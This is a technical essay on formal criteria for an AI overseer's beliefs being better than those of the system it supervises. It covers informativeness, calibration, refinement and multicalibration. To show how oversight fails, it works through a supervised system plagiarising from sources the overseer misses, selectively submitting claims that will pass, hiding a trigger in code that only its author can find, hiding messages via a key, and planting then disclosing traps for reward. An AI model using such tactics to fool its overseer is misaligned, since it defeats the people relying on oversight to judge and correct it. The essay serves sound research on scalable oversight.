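# Formal criteria for an overseer's beliefs being better than those of the system it supervises

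## What has to be shown about an overseer, and why being smarter is not enough

Developers shape much of what an AI system does by judging its output. A person, or a second AI model standing in for one, scores the system's answers or proposed actions, and training then makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. After training, the judge can also approve some actions and block others. The judge is the overseer, O, and the system it judges is the supervised system, S. O may be a person, a model, or a procedure in which people and models work together.

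The arrangement is only as good as O's judgment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, depends on people judging outputs accurately, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that their feedback may become unreliable once models begin to surpass them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how a system could give confident answers that withstand human scrutiny while knowing that they are incorrect. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap in capability widens, so for sufficiently powerful systems they would have AI help the overseer too. Methods of this sort, known as scalable oversight, are still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI lab using such a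 protocol in production.

Many of these proposals assume that the overseer, once it has all this help, knows at least as much as the system it judges. This assumption is hard to define precisely, and it does not work to define it in the obvious way, as O being more intelligent than S.

### The copied book

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls the underlying problem informed oversight. O has to be able to figure out everything S knows about how good a proposed action is. In his example, S has the task of writing original fiction, and O, which is more intelligent than S, rewards good and original work. S copies its story from an obscure novel. O likes the story, doesn't recognise it and gives it a high reward. To detect the plagiarism, O would have to find one book among millions, a search S didn't need to do because it started from the book.

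AI-written research proposals have made the example measurable. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers and then asked models to detect the copying. GPT-4o caught 89.0% of the copies when it was given the source paper, 68.5% when it had to search a database of papers for the source, and 32.7% from memory alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 88.8%, 51.3% and 1.3% under the same conditions. The models had more trouble finding the source than recognising the similarity. GPT-4o had written the copies itself, so a gap in intelligence does not explain why it missed some of them.

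People also miss copied work. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to presume that 50 AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to look for it. The experts found it in 24% of them, counting only cases that the source papers' authors confirmed. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had scored one of the plagiarized documents for novelty and feasibility without noticing the plagiarism.

Every proposal in the detection test was a copy, so a detector that labelled everything plagiarism would have scored 100%. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fixed this in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*. They disguised 95 recent papers in four ways each, making 380 proposals, and ran automatic novelty checks on them twice, once with the source paper in a small pool of reference papers and once with it removed. They also ran the checks on 400 AI-generated ideas that were absent from the earlier literature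 and that researchers later carried out at least in part. The table shows three checks from published AI research systems (AI Scientist v1, CoI-Agent and a filter by Si and colleagues) and ClaimNov, which Liu and colleagues built. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the verdict in all four. The source papers came out after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised them.

| Novelty check | Copies rejected, source in the pool (of 380) | Same copies rejected, source removed | New ideas rejected |
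|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |

Liu and colleagues count a low number in the third column as a success, since a check should pass a proposal that is new relative to the papers it can see. For an overseer that wants to discourage copying, a low number is a problem, because the column shows how many copies it would still punish if it lacked the source. For CoI-Agent and ClaimNov, taking away that one document removes more than nine in ten rejections, even though the judge is as capable as before.

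The last row shows why O should not distrust everything. The filter by Si and colleagues rejects nearly every copy, whether or not the filter has the source, but it also rejects nearly every new idea, and S learns nothing from a reward that is low for everything. O could instead withhold approval only from actions whose merits it cannot confirm, but S would then have to give up actions that are good for reasons that are hard to see.

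### Easy to produce, hard to check

Plagiarism is one example of a wider problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* attributes the problem to the fact that the weaker agent "may think thoughts" the stronger one does not while choosing its action. In one of its examples, S solves a Sudoku puzzle, which must have many solutions for the example to work, and hands over only part of its solution. O wants to reward partial solutions that can be completed. O can also solve the puzzle, but most of the solutions it finds will not match the part S handed over, so O cannot tell whether that part can be completed.

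A comment on the Arbital page distinguishes two cases. In the Sudoku case, S can justify its answer by showing the rest of the grid, and O can reward it for doing so. In the other, O wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. A short proof can show that a picture contains a message, but not that it contains none. Similarly, producing the original novel proves that a story is plagiarized, but nothing comparably brief proves that a story is original. Asking S for an explanation therefore helps least in the cases where it matters most, because the missing argument is one against S's own action.

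O could instead look at how S arrived at the action. Arbital considers this but notes that it requires O to understand something about how S works inside.

### Beliefs as numbers

To compare what O and S know, one needs a way of writing it down. The usual way is to treat a belief as an expected value: the average of the values a quantity might take, each weighted by its probability. Let X be 1 if a story is original and 0 if it is a copy. An overseer that gives the story an 80% chance of being original has the belief

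𝔼_O[X] = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

For a yes-or-no quantity like this one, the expected value is the probability. The notation also covers quantities on a scale, such as U(a), which is how good an action a would be. The reward O gives the action is its estimate 𝔼_O[U(a)]. The system's estimate of X is 𝔼_S[X].

A conditional expectation is the same average over only those cases in which some condition holds. Say that S writes 100 stories, of which 80 are original and 20 copies, and that O runs each through a search of part of the world's books. The search flags 16 of the copies. It also flags 4 of the originals, which happen to share stock phrases with something in print. Of the 20 flagged stories 4 are original, and of the 80 unflagged ones 76 are:

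𝔼[X | flag] = 4/20 = 0.2

𝔼[X | no flag] = 76/80 = 0.95

An overseer that reasons correctly moves from 0.8 to one of these two numbers when it sees the result. The 𝔼 here has no subscript because the expectation is taken under the beliefs of a third party comparing O and S, usually the people deciding whether to rely on O. They also supply the counts of 80 and 20.

The Brier score of a forecast p is its squared difference from the outcome X, (p − X)², so lower is better. An overseer that assigns every story a 0.8 probability of being original scores 0.04 on each original and 0.64 on each copy, an average of 0.16. The search lowers its average to 0.07. S scores 0 because it can identify its copies with certainty.

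The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting the probability it actually holds. If that probability is p and the report is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

and this is smallest when q = p. An overseer that believes 0.8 and says 0.9 can expect 0.17 rather than 0.16. Without this property a good score might reward clever reporting, and it would be weak evidence about anyone's beliefs.

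### Three ways of knowing more

S's perfect score in the example does not make it cleverer than O. One agent can know more than another in at least three ways, and calling an overseer "smarter" does not specify which one applies.

A less intelligent system may have more data than a smarter one. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested AI models as graders of 1,200 answers, many of them to questions in business and finance. A small model (Qwen 2.5 7B) with better reference answers agreed with human graders more than a much stronger model (GPT-4o) did with reference answers written by an AI. They also found that 15 of the 40 AI-written reference answers in the mathematics and reasoning part of MT-Bench, a widely used test, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3.

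It may also draw better inferences from the same data. For example, an agent that can do the division can work out that 113,327 is prime without any new observations, while an agent that can't do the division won't know. Krumdick and colleagues found this gap in their graders. Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with human graders was 0.62 on questions it could answer itself and 0.21 on questions it could not. Giving it a human-written reference answer raised these figures to 0.74 and 0.72, so data can sometimes make up for weaker inference. The mistakes may also be systematic. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a finding by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala that AI judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, and an overseer with that fault would reward errors.

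The third kind of advantage is having thought about the particular action. In Christiano's example, O and S may both have access to the library that holds the novel, and O may be the better reader. S still has the advantage because it went to the novel's shelf and O did not. Greater intelligence helps O search, but the number of shelves can grow faster than any lead in intelligence. Being smarter doesn't give O this kind of advantage, because S, as the one acting, always knows how it picked its action, while O has to reconstruct it.

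### What a criterion has to do

A formal criterion would replace "O knows at least as much as S" with a condition we can write down and argue about. Four requirements follow from the cases above.

A fallible overseer must be able to meet the criterion. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) calls it "totally unachievable" to require that O's estimate be closer to the truth than S's on every question. Even an agent that only learns one more true fact will shift the wrong way on some questions. In the example, the search made O's estimates much better on average but worse for 8 of the 100 stories, the 4 originals it flagged and the 4 copies it missed. Christiano's own proposal, epistemic dominance, therefore depends on whose estimates one would trust from the vantage point.

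The criterion must cover inferences as well as data. If it were based only on the evidence each side had received, O and S would count as equals on whether 113,327 is prime, even if only one of them could do division. Christiano says he is particularly interested in differences of this kind. He would also have liked to compare the two sides' knowledge directly, but he had no definition of knowledge or justified belief, so he works with their beliefs instead.

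The criterion also has to support a conclusion about what S will do, and a good average score can be badly misleading about that. Suppose training rewards S according to O's estimate. An original story gets 0.95 if the search passes it and 0.2 if the search wrongly flags it, for an average of 0.9125. A copy from a book outside the search gets 0.95 every time, if nothing else causes a flag. Copying therefore gets a slightly higher reward than honest work. If S shifts entirely to such copies, O's Brier score goes from 0.07 to about 0.90, although O is no less intelligent and its search works as before. S's choice of action changes which cases O judges, so the criterion has to hold on the cases that S has reason to pick.

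Finally, there must be some way to find out whether the criterion holds. Overall agreement with human graders is a poor guide because, as Krumdick and colleagues point out, it can hide failure on the questions that the judge could not answer. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's biases can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would take 1,000 verified answers without the judge still takes at least 500 with it. The plagiarism studies could get verified answers independently, because Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the source papers' authors and Liu and colleagues had chosen the sources themselves. For an action that no person can evaluate, the evidence would have to come from a proof about O or from some indirect test of what S knows.

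## Comparing the evidence each side has: informativeness

The simplest candidate criterion compares what O and S have observed and ignores what they conclude from it. Economists and statisticians have studied such comparisons since about 1950. They use "more informed" in two senses, which *Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2022) distinguishes. O can be more informed because its information about some question is more accurate than S's, or because it has observed everything S has observed plus something else. If O is more informed only in the first sense, it can still be missing something S knows.

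### Partitions of possible worlds

We can describe an agent's evidence by listing the ways the world might be and saying which of them the agent can tell apart. Suppose S tests a claim that is either true or false, and the result is either positive or negative, so there are four possible worlds. If S sees only the result, it can't tell "true and positive" from "false and positive", so these two worlds go in one group, and the two negative worlds go in another. A set of groups that covers every world without overlapping is called a partition, and each group is called a cell.

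O's partition refines S's, or is finer than S's, if every cell of O's lies inside a single cell of S's. O then always knows which cell S is in. For instance, if O sees S's result and also runs a test of its own, O's partition splits each of S's cells in two. The join of two partitions is the partition of someone who sees both sides' evidence.

Real tests are noisy. To model this, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) includes in each world a random number between 0 and 1 that determines how the tests come out. A test with a 10% error rate might be wrong whenever the number is below 0.1, and another test might be wrong on the same numbers or on different ones. The partitions therefore show how the two tests' errors are related, which can't be worked out from the error rates alone.

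### Blackwell's order

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell ranked tests by how useful they are for making decisions. He called a test an experiment and described it by the probability of each result in each state of the world. He counted one experiment as more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, a decision-maker using the first can achieve any expected losses achievable with the second.

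Suppose a claim is true with probability 0.5, O's test errs 5% of the time, and S's test errs 10% of the time. A decision-maker must approve or reject an action that is safe only if the claim is true. Approving gains 1 if the claim is true and loses 15 if it is false, and rejecting gives 0. Approving therefore has a positive expected value only when the probability that the claim is true is above 15/16, or about 0.94. A positive result on O's test raises that probability to 0.95, just above the threshold. Approving then has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.20, and since half of all results are positive, using O's test gains an average of 0.10 per claim. A positive result on S's test raises the probability to only 0.90, so a decision-maker with S's test alone would reject every action and get 0.

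O's test does at least as well as S's in every other decision too, because one can turn O's test into a copy of S's by adding noise. Flip O's result with probability g. The new error rate is

0.05 × (1 − g) + 0.95 × g,

and this equals 0.10 when g = 1/18, or about 0.056. Anyone holding O's result could flip it this way and then do whatever they would have done with S's test. This operation is garbling. It uses only the result and a random device, and never looks at the truth. Blackwell proved that a garbling is never worth more than the original. The converse is that any test worth no more in every decision must be a garbling. Blackwell's 1951 paper proves this only for cases with two states, and he proved it more generally in 1953. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, sets out a proof for any finite number of states.

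Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of tests unranked. For example, the plagiarism search in the previous section flagged 80% of copies and 5% of originals, while a stricter search might flag 60% of copies and no originals. Garbling the looser search's results can't reproduce the stricter search, because the only way to remove all the false alarms is to never flag anything. Garbling the stricter search's results can't reproduce the looser one either, because raising the detection rate to 80% would require flagging half of the unflagged stories at random, including half of the originals. An overseer that must never accuse an honest author needs the stricter search, but one that cares mostly about catching copies will prefer the looser one.

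Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that a finer partition is always at least as informative in Blackwell's sense, but more informative evidence need not come from a finer partition. In their counterexample, one agent learns the truth exactly, while another sees a meaningless signal with ten equally likely results. The first agent has the better evidence, but its partition isn't finer because it doesn't know which of the ten results came up. This gap is harmless because the results have no bearing on the truth.

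### Good's theorem

It seems obvious that an overseer should want more evidence when gathering it takes no resources. The statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

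An agent who must choose without further evidence can expect at best

max_a 𝔼[U(a)],

the expected value of its best action. If it first sees the result of a free test, with possible results e₁, e₂ and so on, it can expect

Σ_k P(e_k) × max_a 𝔼[U(a) | e_k].

Good's theorem is that this second quantity is never smaller than the first. Let a* be the best action without the test. The agent can still take a* after every result, and the average of 𝔼[U(a*) | e_k] over the results is 𝔼[U(a*)]. Picking the best action after each result does at least as well. The test adds nothing only if one action is best whatever the result. In the approval example, the decision-maker's best option without a test is to reject, which gives 0, and O's test raises this to 0.10.

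The theorem assumes that the agent updates by conditioning, which means that after seeing a result, it restricts its old beliefs to the worlds where that result occurs. Graves extends the theorem to agents who learn things without becoming certain of them, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6", under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide.

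The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of the worlds are fixed, so it doesn't apply to the contest as a whole when S can change its behaviour in response to what O can check, as the plagiarist did by copying from books outside the search. And it compares an agent with a less informed version of itself, so it shows why O should want S's evidence, but not that O already has it.

### Two tests of one claim

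Now suppose both sides test the same 2,000 claims, of which 1,000 are true and 1,000 are false, and their errors are independent given the truth. The results are as follows.

| O's test | S's test | True claims | False claims | Probability of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 855 | 5 | 0.994 |
| Positive | Negative | 95 | 45 | 0.68 |
| Negative | Positive | 45 | 95 | 0.32 |
| Negative | Negative | 5 | 855 | 0.006 |

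O sees only its own test, so after a positive result it estimates the probability at 0.95, which is right given that evidence. But when S's test is negative, the probability given both results is 0.68, so O would lower its estimate if it saw S's result. O therefore lacks relevant evidence that S has, even though O's test is more informative.

In the approval example, O approves every claim for which its own test is positive and earns 0.10 per claim. If O could also see S's result, it would approve only when both tests are positive and would earn (855 − 5 × 15) / 2,000 = 0.39 per claim. Adding S's test therefore nearly quadruples what O can earn, even though that test is worth nothing by itself in this decision.

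The problem gets worse if S can run O's test before submitting claims. S then knows which claims fall in the second row of the table, and if it gains from getting doubtful claims approved, it can submit only those. O would still assign each one a 0.95 probability of being true, even though about a third of them would be false.

The error rates do not show any of this. The next table keeps them at 5% and 10% and changes only how the errors are related, with the same change for true and false claims.

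| How the errors are related | Probability of truth when O's test is positive and S's is negative |
|---|---|
| The tests never err on the same claim | 0.67 |
| The errors are independent | 0.68 |
| S's result is O's result, flipped with probability 1/18 | 0.95 |
| S's test errs whenever O's does | 1 |

In the flipping case, S has only a noisy copy of O's evidence, which O can ignore. In Börgers's terms, O's test makes S's redundant, meaning that someone who has O's result gains nothing in any decision from also seeing S's. Redundancy is weaker than refinement, since O need not know what S saw, but stronger than Blackwell's order. It is what oversight needs for a single isolated decision. Checking whether it holds requires both sides' results on the same cases, not just separate measurements of each side's accuracy.

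As Brooks and colleagues note, Green and Stokey showed in 1978 that when one experiment is more informative than another, it is always *possible* that the better-informed agent knows everything the other knows. In the flipping case, O would know everything S knows if it also saw each flip. Brooks and colleagues found that this is not always possible in larger groups. Suppose that, in Blackwell's sense, one overseer is better informed than two supervisors, and each supervisor is better informed than the same worker. For some experiments ranked this way, no arrangement of the evidence lets everyone know everything that those below them know. This problem never arises when the agents form a single chain of command.

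### When both sides can see more

Redundant evidence can also stop being redundant when other evidence is available. Suppose S holds a randomly chosen key, 0 or 1, and both sides can read a note recording whether the key matches the claim's truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). The key alone carries no information about the claim, so O's 95% accurate test makes it redundant. The note alone carries no information about the claim either. But S can combine the key with the note and know for certain whether the claim is true, while O remains 95% accurate. A system that hides a message in its output has this kind of advantage because it knows the code.

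Blackwell had proved that his order still holds when both sides receive the same extra evidence, provided that this evidence is independent of both tests given the truth. The note isn't independent of the key. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) gives the condition for one signal to be at least as valuable as another whatever else the decision-maker can see. Under this condition, called reveal-or-refine, every result of the better signal must either reveal the truth or show the other signal's result. An overseer that can't settle the question outright therefore needs to know what S saw, even if its own evidence is more accurate.

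Many AI tasks take several steps, and an overseer may have to intervene partway through. In *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, Whitmeyer and Williams (2024) prove that in such cases reveal-or-refine has to hold at every step. An overseer that catches up with S only at the end may reward the finished work correctly but may already have let a bad step through. Blackwell's order is a poor guide to timing in general. In an example that Whitmeyer and Williams adapt from Greenshtein, an agent has one test that is right 75% of the time and another that is right two-thirds of the time, and the agent can pay to wait for the second result. It does better by running the weaker test first, because it makes the same choices in either order but pays to wait in 60% of cases instead of 65%.

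### What S maximises when O has seen more

In the 2016 post *Adequate oversight*, Christiano used a model of perfect Bayesian agents to work out what happens when O's evidence includes S's. S's reward is O's estimate of how good S's action is, so S picks the action for which it *expects* that estimate to be highest.

If the two sides start from the same prior, meaning the same beliefs before any evidence, and O's partition is finer, then

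𝔼[ 𝔼[U(a) | O's evidence] | S's evidence ] = 𝔼[U(a) | S's evidence].

S's best guess about O's better-informed estimate is S's own estimate. In the example with two tests, suppose O sees both results and S sees only its own, which is positive. S believes the claim with probability 0.90. It expects O's test to agree with probability 86%, which would make O's estimate 0.994, and to disagree with probability 14%, which would make it 0.32. The weighted average is again 0.90. An S that wants only approval will therefore behave the same way as an S that wants good outcomes.

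The result depends on O seeing S's evidence. If O sees only its own test and S's result is negative, S believes the claim with probability 0.10 but expects O's estimate to average 0.14 × 0.95 + 0.86 × 0.05 = 0.176. S would then earn more by submitting this claim than by submitting one that both sides know has a 0.15 chance of being true, even though this claim is less likely to be true.

Two agents may also start from different priors. S then has to use its own beliefs to predict what O will observe, but O uses O's beliefs to interpret the observation. With c standing for the cell O ends up in, S maximises

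Σ_c P_S(c | S's evidence) × 𝔼_O[U(a) | c].

This is an expected value that uses S's prior for everything O will observe and O's prior for whatever those observations do not determine.

The mixture can fall outside the range of the two sides' opinions. Suppose S proposes a software patch, which O will run through a set of tests, and a patch that fails is worthless. S thinks the patch has a 90% chance of passing, and that a patch which passes has a 50% chance of being secure. O's figures are 60% and 80%. S alone would put the chance of a secure, passing patch at 0.45, and O alone would put it at 0.48. But the reward S expects is its own probability of a pass times O's probability that a passing patch is secure, which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Experience will soon correct S's view of the tests, but it may not correct O's view of security, since nobody in the example ever observes whether the patch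 is secure. People relying on O would have to accept O's prior on such questions, whatever evidence O collects.

### The same data, different conclusions

The model assumes that each agent knows every consequence of its evidence. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the same limitation in models where every possible expert updates one shared prior on evidence. These models allow for doubt about what evidence an expert has, but not about what the expert takes that evidence to support. Dorst and colleagues call the models' assumptions "simply wrong" for some experts, such as the smartest person in the room.

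The limit is severe for oversight. Suppose S writes a program that scrambles each input, compares the result with a stored number and does something harmful if they match. The scrambling is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, can be undone only by trying inputs one at a time. For most stored numbers, no input matches and the harmful part never runs. O has the complete source code and wants to know whether any input makes the harmful part run.

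The code fully determines whether the trap works, so O's partition is at least as fine as S's on this point, and a perfect Bayesian in O's position would know the answer. A real overseer has to search the possible inputs. If there are 2⁶⁴ of them and O tries a billion a second, trying them all will take about 585 years. S didn't need to search, because it chose the input first and computed the stored number from it. Making O a thousand times faster cuts the time to about seven months, but S can cancel that gain by making the input ten bits longer. O could refuse any program that contains such a comparison, but that would also rule out ordinary password checks, which work the same way.

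S can thus have a decisive argument about its own action that O will never find, even with the same data. The equation that made approval and good outcomes coincide no longer holds, because O's actual estimate is no longer the expected value given O's evidence. Giving O more data, such as everything S saw in training, does not fix this, because O may not be able to use the data as effectively as S does.

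Christiano suggests transparency as a remedy. S would show O the considerations behind its action, giving O the results of thinking that O could not have done alone. In the example, S would give O the input that sets off the trap, and O could confirm it with a single calculation.

However, S's training rewards it for earning approval. Suppose that O, without S's help, would give the program a 0.9 chance of being safe. Revealing the trap would lower S's reward from 0.9 to 0. O could add a bonus for such disclosures, but if O has no other way of catching traps, the bonus would have to be more than 0.9 for disclosure to increase S's reward. S could then earn more by planting a trap and disclosing it than by writing a safe program.

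## Comparing track records: accuracy, calibration and calibration given the other's forecast

The trapped program showed that O can hold all of S's evidence and still reach worse conclusions. A criterion could instead compare their conclusions directly. O and S would each give numerical forecasts on many questions, and people would check whose forecasts were better once the answers were known. "Better" is hard to define here, because the obvious definitions are either impossible to satisfy or much too easy.

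### Closer to the truth on every question

*Towards formalizing universality* rules out the strictest definition as unachievable. That definition requires O's estimate of every quantity to be at least as close to the truth as S's. Suppose, for example, that a die has landed on 3. S gives each face a probability of 1/6. O starts from the same beliefs, learns that the number is odd, and gives 1/3 each to 1, 3 and 5. O is now closer to the truth than S about whether the die landed on 3, but further from it about whether the die landed on 5.

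Any fact short of the whole truth has this effect. Conditioning on a fact E divides the probability of each remaining world by P(E), so every false possibility that survives becomes more likely. The only way for O to do at least as well as S on every quantity X is to have

𝔼_O[X] = λ × 𝔼_S[X] + (1 − λ) × X,

with the same λ between 0 and 1 for all of them. This is because S will be exactly right about some quantities by accident, and O must then be exactly right about them too. Take a bet that pays 1 if the die shows 5 and −1 if it shows 2. S values the bet at 0, which is what it turns out to be worth, but O has ruled out the 2 and values it at 1/3. To meet the criterion, O would have to take probability away from all five wrong faces in equal proportion. Real evidence rarely works like that, since it usually counts against some wrong answers more than others.

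### Calibration

A weaker definition looks at the record as a whole. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. Writing f(p) for the fraction that did turn out true, the calibration score is

K = the average over all cases of (p − f(p))²,

and it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that an agent with coherent probabilities expects its own forecasts to be calibrated. Calibration is also useful to whoever relies on the forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that someone who takes calibrated forecasts at face value and acts on them has no regret afterwards, meaning that no fixed rule for reinterpreting the forecasts would have led to better decisions.

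But a forecaster can be calibrated and know almost nothing. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) point out in *Comparing Probability Forecasters* that a forecaster who always announces the base rate is calibrated but useless. In the plagiarism example, the overseer that gives every story a 0.8 chance of being original and the overseer that runs the search are both perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.16 and the second 0.07.

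The Brier score B can tell them apart because it has two parts,

B = K + R,

where R, the refinement score, is the average of f(p) × (1 − f(p)). R measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases that received the same forecast. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with a place where it rains every other day:

| Forecasts | K | R | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on rainy days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
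| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% on rainy days, 25% on dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The third forecaster is miscalibrated, but it sorted the days perfectly, so anyone with its record could correct its numbers. No correction would make the second forecaster's calibrated forecasts useful. A calibrated overseer may therefore know far less than a miscalibrated system.

### Calibration without knowledge

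A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the base rate. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster cannot randomise, Nature can prevent calibration by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. But if the forecaster can pick its forecast at random, and Nature has to settle the weather before seeing the pick, the forecaster can bring its forecasts and the observed frequencies as close together as it likes, on any sequence of weather.

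*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) outlines one explanation. A forecaster who could see Nature's probability of rain each day before forecasting could announce it, rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/m. Over T days, the rounding would add at most T/m to the total error. Chance would add about √(mT), because each of the m possible forecasts covers about T/m days and the effect of luck grows with the square root of that number. With m near T^(1/3), both terms are about T^(2/3), so the error per day shrinks towards zero as T grows. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a forecaster who can't see Nature's probability can do just as well by randomising properly, using only the record of past forecasts and outcomes.

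A long record of calibrated forecasts is weak evidence that the overseer knows anything about the cases it judged, even if the system chose those cases to be difficult. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

### Refinement

DeGroot and Fienberg proposed an ordering for forecasters who are already calibrated. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if one can add noise to A's forecasts and get calibrated forecasts that are distributed like B's. Let ν_A(x) be how often A forecasts x, and let h(y | x) be the probability that the noise turns x into y. The conditions are

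Σ_x h(y | x) × ν_A(x) = ν_B(y)

Σ_x h(y | x) × x × ν_A(x) = y × ν_B(y)

for every y. The first makes the frequencies match, and the second keeps the noisy forecasts calibrated. For calibrated forecasters this is the same as Blackwell's order, so the more refined forecaster is at least as good in every decision and under every proper scoring rule.

It also leaves many pairs unranked, as Blackwell's order does, and for those pairs the Brier score can mislead. The looser plagiarism search from the earlier sections scores 0.070, slightly better than the 0.073 of the stricter one, which flags 60% of copies and no originals. Suppose penalising a copy gains 1 and penalising an original loses 9, so a penalty is worthwhile only when the chance of copying is above 90%. A flag from the looser search means an 80% chance of copying, so an overseer using it never penalises anyone and gets 0. An overseer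 using the stricter search penalises 12 copies in every 100 stories and gains 12. Foster and Hart (2026) show that this problem is general. A forecaster that is calibrated by the Brier score is calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, but one forecaster can have better refinement than another under the Brier score and worse refinement under a different rule.

In the preceding section's example of two tests with independent errors, O wins by all of these measures. Both sides are calibrated. O's Brier score is 0.0475 and S's is 0.09, and O is more refined because its test is more informative. S's forecast still adds information, since someone who saw both could score 0.0355, a quarter less than O.

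DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, gives a more extreme case. Two calibrated experts always give the event a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. They both say 1/4 in 1/16 of cases, both say 3/4 in 9/16, and disagree in the rest, and the event happens exactly when they agree. Each expert has a Brier score of 0.1875, but someone who hears both forecasts can always predict the outcome correctly.

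DeGroot and Fienberg give the condition under which a second forecast is superfluous. If O is calibrated, it is that

𝔼[X | 𝔼_O[X] = o, 𝔼_S[X] = s] = o

for every pair of forecasts o and s that occurs. O's number must stay correct after one learns S's number. This condition also protects O against some kinds of selection. If S chooses which claims to submit by looking only at the two forecasts, O remains calibrated on whatever S submits. The condition fails in the example with independent errors, which is why S could get doubtful claims past O there.

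### Forecast encompassing

A simple check of this condition, which economists call forecast encompassing, mixes the two forecasts:

(1 − w) × 𝔼_O[X] + w × 𝔼_S[X].

The weight that gives the lowest Brier score is

w* = 𝔼[(X − 𝔼_O[X]) × (𝔼_S[X] − 𝔼_O[X])] / 𝔼[(𝔼_S[X] − 𝔼_O[X])²].

O encompasses S if w*, the weight on S in the best mixture of their forecasts, is 0. When O's and S's tests are independent, w* is 0.29, and the mixture scores 0.039, compared with 0.0475 for O alone. When S's result is only a noisy copy of O's, w* is 0.

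The check can miss information because it considers only weighted averages. The following 1,000 claims show how.

| O's forecast | S's forecast | Claims | True claims | Fraction true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 400 | 320 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 400 | 120 | 0.30 |

Both forecasters are calibrated, and O encompasses S. A high forecast from S makes the claim more likely when O's forecast is high and less likely when O's is low, and these two effects cancel in the calculation of w*. But when O forecasts 0.25 and S forecasts 0.65, the claim is almost certainly false. Foster and Hart draw the same distinction in *Calibeating*, where matching the best weighted average of several forecasts is a weaker achievement than matching the best function of them.

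### Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

One can generalise the condition by asking O to stay calibrated on every group of cases that some class of tests picks out. A test c looks at the case and at O's forecast and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the case belongs to the group. S's forecast can count as part of the case. O's multicalibration error is

max over tests c of Σ_v |𝔼[c × 1(𝔼_O[X] = v) × (v − X)]|,

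where 1(𝔼_O[X] = v) is 1 when O's forecast is v and 0 otherwise. For each test, one sorts the selected cases by O's forecast, finds the gap between forecast and outcome in each pile, and adds up the sizes of the gaps. The worst test sets the score.

In the example with independent errors, the test "S's result is negative" selects 140 claims to which O gave 0.95. O expected 133 of them to be true, and 95 were. The test also selects 860 claims to which O gave 0.05. O expected 43 of them to be true, and 5 were. Each gap is 38 claims, and together they make 76 out of 2,000, an error of 0.038, although O's ordinary calibration error is 0.

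Outcome indistinguishability expresses a closely related requirement. Make a second copy of O's record and replace each real outcome with a simulated one, drawn at random with the probability O announced. O passes if no test in the class can tell the real record from the simulated one by more than some small margin. Write A(1) for the probability that a test answers "real" when the outcome is 1, and A(0) for the same when it is 0. The rate at which it answers "real" then differs between the two records by

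𝔼[(A(1) − A(0)) × (X − 𝔼_O[X])].

The test can thus tell the records apart only to the extent that A(1) − A(0) predicts O's errors.

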